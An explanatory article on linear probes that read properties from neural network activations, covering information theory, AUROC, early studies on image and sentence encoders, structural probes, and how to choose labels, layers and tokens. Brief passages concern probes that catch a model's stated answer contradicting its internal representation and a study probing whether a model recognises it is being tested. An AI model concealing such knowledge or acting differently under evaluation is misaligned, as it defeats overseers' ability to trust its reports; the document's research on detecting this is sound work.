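# Linear probes: reading from a neural network's activations what its outputs do not state

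## What a linear probe is and what it can measure

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network, without changing the network, to find out which properties of an input they can read from those numbers. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) named these classifiers and compared them with thermometers, which can take readings at many places at once. Researchers have since used probes to look for properties that a network's output doesn't state, such as the grammar of a sentence or the truth of a claim. Most of the disputes about probes concern what a probe's score means, which is much harder to work out than fitting the probe.

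### Layers, activations and output scores

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants called weights. An image classifier, for instance, passes the brightness values of an image's pixels through a series of stages called layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes on the resulting list of numbers. The list that one layer produces for one input is called an activation. It is a vector, so you can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

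Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly running labelled examples through it, measuring the error and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Probing normally begins after training has finished. The network is frozen while researchers fit the probe, meaning that its weights stay fixed.

The last layer turns the final activation into one score for each possible answer, for example a thousand scores for a thousand kinds of object. The softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

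A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for every token at every layer. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a shared channel. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptrons transform each position separately. In a model that reads only from left to right, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026), so a probe at the tenth token cannot pick up anything from the eleventh. The final scores, called logits, rank every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one.

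### The probe

Alain and Bengio write the probe as

softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation, *W* is a table of weights with one row per label, and *b* holds one constant per label. Each label gets a weighted sum of the activation's components plus its constant, and softmax turns these sums into probabilities. To fit the probe, a researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels and searches for the *W* and *b* that give the right labels the highest probabilities. This search is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. For a quantity such as speed, the probe omits the softmax and predicts the number directly.

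With only two labels, a linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activation's components, plus a constant, and checks its sign. For example, a probe for activations with two components might compute 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 4. The activation (3, 1) gives 1, so the probe predicts yes, with a probability of about 0.73. The activation (2, 1) gives −1, so the probe predicts no. The points where the sum is zero form the boundary between yes and no, and "linear" here means that this boundary is flat. It is a straight line with two components, a plane with three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane, with several thousand.

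Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used this construction to define concepts such as "striped". They collected pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, ran both through a trained image network, and fitted a linear classifier to the activations at one layer. They took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the direction of "striped" in that layer. For some concepts, they used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine.

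A probe at an intermediate layer uses the same formula as the network's own last layer, but has its own weights. Its labels can also differ from the network's. Alain and Bengio state the general question with a blank: "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?"

### Three ways in which a property can go unstated

Sometimes the network's output cannot express the property. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a picture of elephant skin with no elephant outline. The network assigned 81.4% probability to "Indian elephant". Its labels are kinds of object, so it had no label for the texture itself. The colours and textures that Kim and colleagues studied were also absent from their networks' labels.

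In this situation there is no statement to compare with the probe's output, so the evidence has to come from testing whether the probe predicts the property for pictures outside its training set, and whether it does better than a probe on the same network before any training. The second comparison is needed because a high score may owe nothing to what the network learned. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that, in pictures of large letters built out of small ones, both the large letter and the small one could be decoded from an untrained network, AlexNet, with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

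A language model can describe almost any property in words. If a chatbot answers a chemistry question without mentioning that the question looks like part of an exam, perhaps nobody asked. A researcher can ask the model about the property on the same inputs and compare its answers with the probe's. If the answers are as accurate as the probe, the probe is at most more convenient. Any reasoning that the model writes before its answer also counts as output, so a property mentioned there has not gone unstated.

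In the remaining case, the one that worries people, the model is asked and its answer contradicts the probe. For example, it replies that a claim is true while a probe on its activations classes the claim as false. One of the two must be wrong, and to find out which, a researcher needs correct labels from an outside source and enough disagreements to compare their accuracy. The researcher also needs to check the scores behind the answer, because a model that prints YES may have scored NO only slightly lower, and that small margin can carry information that the printed word omits. Even when the probe is clearly more accurate, it does not explain why the model answered wrongly. The model may have followed an instruction or repeated a common error, and telling such explanations apart takes experiments that change the instruction or the activations.

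*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports tests of networks on pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. After ordinary training, AlexNet gave the label of the outline for 16.4% of the pictures and the label of the surface for 41.8%. Yet the later layers of such networks yielded more information about the outline than the answers reflected. The network can answer "knife", but it gives only one top answer, and that answer more often matches the surface.

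### Information present and information accessible

Information theory gives reasons to doubt that a good probe score proves either that the network has worked out something new or that its layers hold information missing from its output.

The relevant quantity is mutual information, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) writes it, for an activation *R* and a property *A*, as

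I(*R*; *A*) = H(*A*) − H(*A* | *R*)

H(*A*) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, and H(*A* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half the photographs in a collection show a lion, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen photograph shows one, and an activation can remove at most that bit.

The data processing inequality concerns what happens to this quantity along a chain of calculations. If *Y* depends on *X*, and *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

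I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

If a layer produces identical activations for two different photographs, every later layer receives identical numbers for both, so no later calculation can separate them. The same limit applies to information about a property of the input. *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization* (2022) states that each hidden layer contains at most as much information about the right answer as the one before. In a language model, this limit applies to a layer as a whole, across all token positions. The information at a single token can grow with depth, because attention brings in material from earlier tokens.

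Alain and Bengio nevertheless observed that probes for the network's own classes get better with depth. In ResNet-50, their error fell from 99% at the pixels to 31% at the deepest layer they list. They explained this by distinguishing the amount of information from its form. They print a photograph of a lion next to the same file as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information as the photograph (more, by their account), but a person facing a lion could not decipher them in time.

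A layer can discard information and still make a property easier for a linear probe to read. Suppose an activation is a single number, −1, 0 or 1, and the property is "is not zero". A linear probe on one number can only set a threshold, and no threshold separates 0 from both −1 and 1, so the probe gets at most two of the three cases right. If the next layer squares the number, the three cases become 1, 0 and 1, and a threshold at 0.5 gets them all right, although −1 and 1 can no longer be told apart. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) cautions for this reason against reading rising scores in deeper layers as a sign that lost information has been restored, because those layers have only made the remaining information easier for a linear probe to pick up.

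One direct measure of access is usable information, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020 and Ghorbani (2026) uses in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*. To compute it, one fixes a family of readouts, such as all linear probes, and measures how much seeing the activation reduces the prediction error of the family's best member. Unlike Shannon information, usable information can rise from layer to layer. It is also defined only relative to the chosen family, so a claim that a layer "contains" a property is incomplete unless one names the family. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) takes a similar approach, using BERT, an early language model, as its example. BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about any task as the original sentence does, but they are far more useful in practice.

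In current language models, the activation at the last token almost certainly contains enough information to identify the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard conditions on how training starts and proceeds, two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation there. The paper also reports no collisions among about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts. Using the activations at every token of one layer, the researchers reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the small model GPT-2 without an error. Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same starting vector. Different prompts can still produce activations that are close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest were 0.001 apart.

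Whatever follows from the prompt is still in the last activation in some form. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a property is missing, and Barez and colleagues list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum is enough to extract the property, which is a narrower finding than Alain and Bengio's question suggests.

### AUROC

Many probe studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting as half.

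Suppose a probe scores four statements for falsehood, giving the two false ones 0.9 and 0.4 and the two true ones 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a false statement with a true one, and the false statement scores higher in all but one, where it gets 0.4 and the true statement gets 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in the right order, which here is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

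Accuracy on the same four statements depends on the cut-off. The probe classifies two correctly with a cut-off of 0.5 and three with a cut-off of 0.3. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, which makes it useful for comparing probes, but a deployed monitor needs a cut-off and AUROC does not supply one. AUROC also helps identify classifiers that are accurate only because one class is rare. If one statement in a hundred is false, a classifier that labels every statement true is 99% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

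### What a score leaves open

A probe may learn the task itself. With enough weights of its own and few examples, it can fit labels that have little to do with the network. Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of pictures yields a direction in activation space. They typically repeated the fitting 500 times with new random pictures and kept only concepts whose results were consistent across runs.

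A probe may detect a cue in the text instead of the property it was trained to detect. Activations that preserve the whole prompt also preserve its length and stock phrases. If the false statements in a dataset happen to be longer than the true ones, a probe that detects length will appear to detect truth.

A network's output may contain information even when a linear probe predicts it better than a direct calculation from that output does. Ghorbani looked for hidden knowledge of physics in networks that generate human movement. In one network, a linear probe on a layer predicted the balance of the finished movement with an R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.85, against 0.78 for the balance computed from the network's own interim output. When Ghorbani fitted flexible readouts to both with equal care, the output reached 0.89 and the layer 0.86, and adding the layer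 to the output did not improve the prediction. This is one preprint on one kind of network, and the fall rate of jumps was an exception. But by the data processing inequality, the same caution applies to any output computed from the probed activations.

A linear probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. An activation can contain leftovers from earlier steps that, as Barez and colleagues note, no later step uses. A probe can read these just as well as the information that determines the answer.

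## The first probes, 2016 to 2019

Researchers fitted simple classifiers to the layers of trained networks before anyone called those classifiers probes. In *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011) measured how well each successive layer suited the problem the network had learned. According to Alain and Bengio, the researchers applied a nonlinear transformation (kernel principal component analysis) to each layer's activations, kept the first *d* components, and fitted the best linear classifier to those. A smaller *d* was enough for good performance in deeper layers. The networks had few layers, and the training sets had only 10,000 pictures. Alain and Bengio dropped the nonlinear transformation and fitted the classifier directly to the activations of much larger networks.

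### Four experiments on image networks

In all of Alain and Bengio's experiments, the probes predicted the same set of classes as the network's last layer: digits in two experiments, and the thousand object classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in the other two. The results therefore describe how a network's answer becomes readable from layer to layer, but they don't reveal any property of the picture that the network's output leaves out.

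The first network recognises handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. It has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the picture, followed by two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Alain and Bengio put a probe before and after nearly every step of the calculation, both before training, when the weights were random, and after it. In the untrained network, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% along the layers. The biggest improvement came from the first step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Random weighted sums followed by such a step give a linear probe many nonlinear functions of the picture to combine, which is nearly enough to classify digits. A probe's 98% accuracy on digits is therefore very weak evidence that the network has learned anything. After training, the error fell at every step except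 for a small kink at the first fully connected layer.

The second experiment used ResNet-50, in which each block adds a correction to its input, turning *x* into *x* + *r*(*x*). People disagreed about whether such blocks gradually refine one representation or change it more fundamentally. Alain and Bengio fitted a probe after each of the 16 blocks of a network that others had already trained on ImageNet. The error fell almost steadily from 0.99 to 0.31. On held-out pictures, it rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77, between the seventh and eighth blocks. Alain and Bengio called this pattern "greedy" because every block seems to bring the answer closer, although training measures error only at the last layer.

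Part of the fall in error may be due to the later probes having more numbers to work with. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel (the map of responses that one filter produces) over the whole picture, which leaves one number per channel. The early blocks have 256 channels and the last ones 2,048, so the last probes had eight times as many numbers as the early ones. If the researchers averaged the input in the same way, the probe there had only the picture's mean red, green and blue values, and an error of 99% is no surprise. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so extra numbers can't explain the whole trend.

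Inception v3, the network in the third experiment, had the same problem to a greater degree. Its first few layers produce a few million numbers each, and a linear probe for a thousand classes needs a thousand weights for every one of them. A single probe would take up several gigabytes, more than the network itself. Alain and Bengio therefore gave each probe a fixed random set of 1,000 numbers from its layer. They admitted that this favours a layer with 4,000 numbers over one with 426,320 and found no fair alternative, though 13 of their 17 probes were at layers with more than 100,000. After about two weeks of training, the probes' error again fell smoothly with depth. They also checked whether a side branch that Inception's designers had added to help training learned faster than the main branch, and found it slightly ahead.

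For the last experiment, they built a network of 128 fully connected layers with 128 units each, far too many layers for ordinary training on MNIST to succeed. They then added a skip connection, which carries the input past the first half of the layers straight to the second half. With this connection the network trained normally, and its error fell with no sign of a problem. Probes after 2,000 training steps showed that no useful signal passed through the first half, even though its weights were not zero. Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to what people later wanted from probes. It exposed a fact that nobody could have seen in the network's output, although that fact was about the network rather than the input.

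The paper also contains practical advice, much of which still applies:

- Cut the connection through which a probe's errors could change the network's weights. Otherwise the measurement alters the thing it measures.
- Prefer the error on held-out data to the error on the training data, since a probe with too many inputs can fit even random labels.
- If a layer is too large, take a random subset of its numbers or average over positions. Learning a projection to fewer dimensions is possible too, but the projection can take more storage than the probe.
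- With a finished network, compute the activations once and save them. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 pictures per second through ResNet-50, but could read 6,000 per second from disk.

Several people had suggested probes with more than one layer. Alain and Bengio thought this was premature because the fitting would no longer be guaranteed to find the best solution. They accepted small imperfections in the fitting, as long as the measurements helped researchers understand the network.

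Alain and Bengio raised the question of other factors in only a few lines and did not test it experimentally. Researchers working on language were already using other labels that year.

### Sentence vectors

Many language systems of the time used an encoder to turn a sentence into a vector of fixed size and a decoder to produce the output from that vector. The encoder was often an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and updates a running vector. The resulting sentence vector is an activation that represents the whole sentence. The training data for a translation system contains, for example, English sentences and their French translations, but no labels such as "past tense" or "noun phrase". A probe for one of these labels therefore tests for information that the system has no direct way of stating.

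Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, tested whether a translation system learns the grammar of the source language as a by-product. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) later reused two of the tasks and describe them in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. One is to predict the tense of the main verb. The other is to predict the sequence of the largest phrases in the sentence, with 19 classes for the most common sequences and a twentieth for all others. Shi and colleagues used a logistic regression as their probe, which is linear and has the same formula as Alain and Bengio's. They concluded that the encoder had learned some kinds of syntax and missed others.

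Conneau and colleagues doubted the tense result because it was not clear to them that the test sentences used different verbs from the training sentences. If "walked" appears in both, a probe can learn to link that word with the past without detecting tense in general. A later study makes it less likely that the syntax result was specific to one language pair. Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, trained translation systems from English into six languages and predicted, for each English word, the labels of the phrases that contain it. The encoders had learned similar English syntax whatever the target language was. They relied on explicit grammatical cues in the words, so a good part of the syntax was visible on the surface of the sentence.

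One way to deal with such cues is to write the sentences oneself. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) proposed constructing sentence sets to test whether sentence vectors contain specific pieces of meaning, such as who did what to whom. "The professor helped the student" and "the student helped the professor" contain the same words, so a probe that only detects words cannot separate them. If a probe does separate sentences like these, their vectors must hold some information about how the words combine. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) extended this approach with generated sentences and tasks designed to test for that information.

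Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, chose simpler properties: a sentence's length, the words it contains, and their order. They compared two kinds of sentence vector, the average of the sentence's word vectors and a vector from an LSTM autoencoder, which is an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce the input sentence. Their probe was a neural network with one hidden layer, so it was not linear. They trained it on examples from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested it on 25,000 others.

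On the length task, the probe had to choose among eight ranges of sentence length, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 20.1% of the time. With the autoencoder's vectors, accuracy was between 82% and 87% once the vectors had enough dimensions. With averaged word vectors it was between 45% and 65%, which surprised the researchers, since dividing by the number of words should remove information about length. They replaced every word with a random one and accuracy hardly changed, so the probe was not relying on particular words typical of long sentences. It could instead use the magnitude of the average vector, which shrinks as sentences get longer because the components of word vectors scatter around zero.

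The word-order task shows that a probe can succeed without reading the answer from the sentence vector. The probe received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and had to decide which word came first. It reached 91% with the largest autoencoder vectors and 70% with the averages, although an average is the same for any order of the words. Adi and colleagues then trained the probe on the two words alone. Accuracy was only about three points lower than with the averages, because the probe had mostly learned that some English words tend to come before others. The drop from the autoencoder's accuracy was large, so its vectors did record the order. Shuffling the words of the test sentences confirmed this, because accuracy fell to chance with the averages but changed little with the autoencoder.

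The autoencoder's output is a copy of the sentence, so anyone can read all three properties from it, for example by counting the words. Still, the study showed that a probe can recover a property from a vector that nobody trained to encode it, though the reason for the success may be uninteresting. Adi and colleagues also assumed that if a probe cannot predict a property, the vector doesn't encode it, or at least not in a useful way. A result from Conneau and colleagues shows that it is safer to conclude only that the vector doesn't encode the property usefully.

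### Ten tasks and a linear comparison

Conneau and colleagues combined this line of work into ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from a collection of books. They controlled for cues more carefully than their predecessors. In the tense task, for example, no main verb form occurs in both the training and the test sentences, and in the tree-depth task they chose sentences so that depth was no longer correlated with length. They tested three encoder designs, each trained in seven ways and also left untrained.

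Their main results come from a probe with one hidden layer, but they repeated everything with logistic regression, which is a linear probe. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one of the designs, an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the highest value of each component. The translation encoder learned to translate English into French. Every column with a probe except the last uses the linear one.

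| What the probe predicts | Commonest class | Average of word vectors | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder | Translation encoder, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 54.8 | 66.2 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | not reported |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 32.3 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of the largest phrases | 5.0 | 63.1 | 68.8 | 80.5 | 81.9 |
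| Two neighbouring words swapped or not | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 87.8 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 81.9 | 84.6 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 89.1 |
| One noun or verb replaced or not | 50.0 | 50.3 | 73.0 | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| Two clauses swapped or not | 50.0 | 52.7 | 69.1 | 71.8 | 75.4 |

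The scores in the last two columns are close. The nonlinear probe gains more than three points on only three tasks, those about tree depth, replaced words and swapped clauses. Conneau and colleagues concluded that a linear readout can extract most of these properties.

It's less clear how much the encoder gained from its training. Learning to translate raised the score for phrase sequences by almost 12 points over the untrained encoder, and the scores for subject and object by about four, but it made no real difference for tense. Even the untrained encoder had some linguistic information, because it started from pretrained word vectors. Tense is also easy to predict without identifying the main verb. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is the most common tense in the sentence, so an average over all the words usually gives the right answer. The 87.8% in the table measures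 how well a probe can recover tense, which the translation system never had to name, but it is almost no evidence of whether the system can find a main verb.

An automatic parser had produced many of the labels, and some were wrong. One of the researchers checked 200 sentences per task by hand and found that only 84% of the phrase sequences were correct. One encoder had been trained to output this parser's trees, and a linear probe on it scored 88.7% for phrase sequences. Because that score is higher than 84%, the encoder had evidently learned some of the parser's mistakes too. It was the only encoder in the study trained to output anything like the probed labels.

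The word-content task is the exception to Adi and colleagues' premise. When the same design was trained as an autoencoder, the linear probe named the right word in only 17.5% of sentences, compared with 88.8% before any training. But an autoencoder's decoder has to rebuild the sentence from the vector, so the vector needs to carry information about the words. Conneau and colleagues suspected that the vector stored the words in a form too complicated for their classifier to read.

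### A parse tree as a set of distances

In each of these tasks, the probe predicts a single label, whereas a parse tree relates every word of a sentence to every other. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole trees in the activations of ELMo and BERT, two language models trained on plain text without parse trees.

They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree, by way of "to", "ran" and "chef". "Chef" is only one link from "was", because the chef was out of food. Given all the distances in a sentence, one can rebuild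 the tree by joining every pair of words at distance one.

Hewitt and Manning multiplied the activation of each word by a matrix *B*, the same for all sentences, and predicted the tree distance between words *i* and *j* as

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

This is the squared straight-line distance between the two activations after the multiplication. To fit *B*, they minimised the absolute difference between this number and the true distance in the tree, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence and summed over the training sentences. The squared distance gave better results than the distance itself, and a small example shows why it suits a tree. If "was" is at (0, 0, 0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "ran" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1, 1, 1), then every link in the tree is a step of length one in a new direction. The squared distance from "was" to "store" is 1 + 1 +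 1 + 1 = 4, which matches the tree, while the ordinary distance is 2.

The matrix *B* is a linear map, and people usually count the structural probe as linear. However, its prediction is not a weighted sum of the activation's components, because squaring multiplies components with each other. The probe is still very restricted, with no hidden layer and no weights besides *B*.

Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by joining the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then counting how many of the true links it contained, ignoring their direction. The best layer of the larger BERT model got 82.5% of the links right, and the best layer of ELMo got 77.0%. Linking each word to the next gets 48.9%. The strongest baseline was a version of ELMo whose context layer had random weights. The probe reached 59.8% on it, mostly with trees that differ little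 from a chain of neighbouring words. So the probe could not learn to parse from just any informative vectors. The gap of almost 23 points between BERT and this baseline is far larger than any gain from training in Conneau and colleagues' table, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

The distances don't indicate which of two linked words depends on the other. To determine this, Hewitt and Manning fitted a second matrix to make the squared length of each word's transformed vector match the word's depth in the tree, counted from the root. The word with the smallest predicted depth was the true root in 90.1% of sentences for one layer of the larger BERT model, compared with 64.4% for the random-weight version of ELMo. They also restricted *B* to fewer output dimensions to see how many the trees needed. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, although the model's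 activations have 1,024.

A reviewer objected that Hewitt and Manning could just as well have trained a probe to identify the word on which each word depends. They agreed that a deep neural network in place of their probe would almost certainly parse better. They preferred the stricter test because success would support a specific claim about geometry, that a single linear map makes the distances between all pairs of words roughly match their distances in the parse tree. Some of the recovered trees on Hewitt's blog attach "the" to a verb, which no parser would do, though they keep subjects close to their verbs even when several other nouns come between them. Hewitt adds there that a probe cannot show whether a model has learned syntax, only whether the model encodes syntax "in a manner extractable by my probe".

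The distances also leave out the type of each link, such as subject or object. To address this gap, *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) looks for type and direction as well. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still applies the original method to every layer of current language models, with the same formula and kind of loss, and with the output of *B* set to 64 dimensions.

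## Choosing labels and activations and fitting the probe

Before fitting a probe, a researcher has to collect inputs, decide where their labels come from, and pick one of the many activations the network computes for each one. Mistakes in these steps are easy to miss because a badly planned probe can still get a high score.

### Where the labels come from

Labels can come from facts about the world. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took a list of large cities and wrote one true and one false statement about each, such as the false statement "The city of Baghdad is in China". They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, because otherwise a probe might have learned that statements ending in "China" are usually true. These labels don't depend on the model, so they can reveal cases where its answer is wrong and the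 probe is right. But they only work if the model knows the facts, since no probe can find where Baghdad is in the activations of a model that never learned it. Marks and Tegmark therefore kept to simple, uncontroversial statements. However, the true statements in their data are also widely believed, so a probe trained on them can't distinguish being true from being widely believed.

Labels from outside the model can also be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, fitted probes to CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. They read the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that their probe had classed as ungrammatical, and found that most were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three large language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000, compared with 13% in an earlier check by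 native speakers. It therefore helps to read the examples a probe appears to get wrong before concluding that the probe is at fault.

Labels can also come from how the researcher built the input. In *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), each prompt lists 20 objects and the boxes they are in, and the label is a box's position in the list. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the researchers inject one of nine sentences into a model's activations at an early layer, and the probe predicts which one from the activations at a later layer. These labels are correct by construction, but they describe what the researcher put in, which the model may not have used.

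Some properties can't be checked directly, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested. For this property, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) labels each prompt by whether it is about testing or deployment. This assumes that the model recognises the difference and that the two sets of prompts don't differ in some simpler way, such as length. The second assumption can easily be false, so the researchers also tried classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens.

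The remaining source of labels is the model's own behaviour. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked the language model Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in its answers to trivia questions, and probed its activations for the rating. This is a sensible way to study how the model arrives at the rating, but it can't show that the model is less confident than it claims, because the claim is the label. To find what a model leaves unsaid, a researcher needs labels that can contradict what it says. If a model wrongly calls 100 false statements true, for example, a probe trained on its answers is marked wrong for classing any of them as false.

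This problem affects only labels that repeat the model's statement. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether the program a model is about to write will be correct. The label depends on the model's behaviour, but the model never states it. Some methods need no labels. For instance, in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), Saurez, Lee and Har take the direction for "France" from the model's activation for that word.

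### Choosing a layer

Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the image networks' own output classes and became more accurate almost all the way to the last layer. That layer computes the class scores as weighted sums of the final activation, so training tends to make those classes easy for a linear probe to read from that activation. In a language model, training similarly tends to make the next token easy to read from the final activation. Training doesn't favor keeping an unstated property easy to read there unless the property helps predict that token.

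Recent results fit this explanation. In the study of code correctness, the probe's AUROC peaked at layer 30 and declined towards layer 36. The researchers suggest that the last layers move from representing general meaning to choosing the next token. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a probe for errors planted in chains of arithmetic had an accuracy of 50.0% at layer 0, 89.7% at layer 10, 95.3% at layer 25 and 91.7% at layer 36 of a 36-layer model. Both peaks are well past the midpoint, but other studies chose earlier layers. Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 of a 40-layer model, and Kantamneni and colleagues found layer 20 of 42 best on average across 113 datasets.

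Probes on late layers do better when the model is about to state the property. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 models for the last letter of a word after a prompt that asks for that letter. Accuracy reaches a local peak about a tenth of the way through the network and rises again in the second half, much further in the larger models. When the prompt mentions the word but doesn't ask for the letter, accuracy does not grow with model size.

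The exact choice of layer often matters little. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports that the three best candidate layers of each tested model differed by less than 0.015 in the correlation the study measured.

### Choosing a token

In a model that processes text from left to right, the chosen token has to come after the relevant text. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token of every prompt for this reason. The last token isn't always the best choice, as some of Acharya and colleagues' results show. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percentage points above a surface baseline, which is a classifier given only the text (here, only the word). The first two columns of numbers come from a sentence that mentions the word but contains no question about it. All figures are averages over the 16 models.

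| Property of the word | Last token of the word | Average over the word's tokens | Last token of a question about the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 43.4 | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| Last letter | 31.4 | 17.7 | 35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 13.5 | 16.5 | 28.3 |
| Number of letters | 0.3 | −4.8 | 19.3 |

A linear probe reads a word's last letter best from the activations at the end of the word, and averaging activations across the word dilutes it. The average works better for the first letter. A probe can hardly read the number of letters from the word itself but can read it after a question about it, so a study that probed only the word would miss it.

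For whole statements, the activations at the final punctuation mark are often a good choice. Marks and Tegmark copied activations between prompts that differed in a single city to see which ones affected the model's answer. The ones that did were at the city's name, the last word of the statement, the full stop after it, and the end of the prompt. They chose the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes varied mostly with the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed their own cluster. The largest of their three models showed this pattern for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words, so the choice needs checking for each model and dataset.

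The best layer can also depend on the token. Kumaran and colleagues changed activations at several tokens. Changes at the line break after the answer affected the stated confidence most at layers 21 to 25, while changes at the colon just before the rating had the most effect at layers 30 to 35. A researcher who fixes the layer before comparing tokens could therefore miss the best combination.

Chat models add tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares activations at three of these tokens with an average over the task text. In Gemma-3-27B, the three tokens gave similar results and the average did visibly worse. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless uses averages throughout, which makes sense if no single token reliably carries the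 behaviour. For multiple-choice questions, a probe can read one token per option, as in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), so a four-option question provides four examples.

Software can also pick the wrong token without any warning. To process prompts of different lengths together, it pads the shorter ones with blank tokens. Acharya and colleagues at first wrote their code as if the blanks came after the text, but for Gemma-2 models they come before it. In the affected runs, Gemma-2-9B seemed to name a word's first letter correctly 9.8% of the time. When they ran the prompts one at a time, it was right every time.

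### Splitting the data

Conneau and colleagues made sure that no main verb form in their tense task appeared in both the training and the test sentences. The same precaution applies whenever several examples share a word, a passage or a prompt, because a random split lets the probe score well by recognising what they share.

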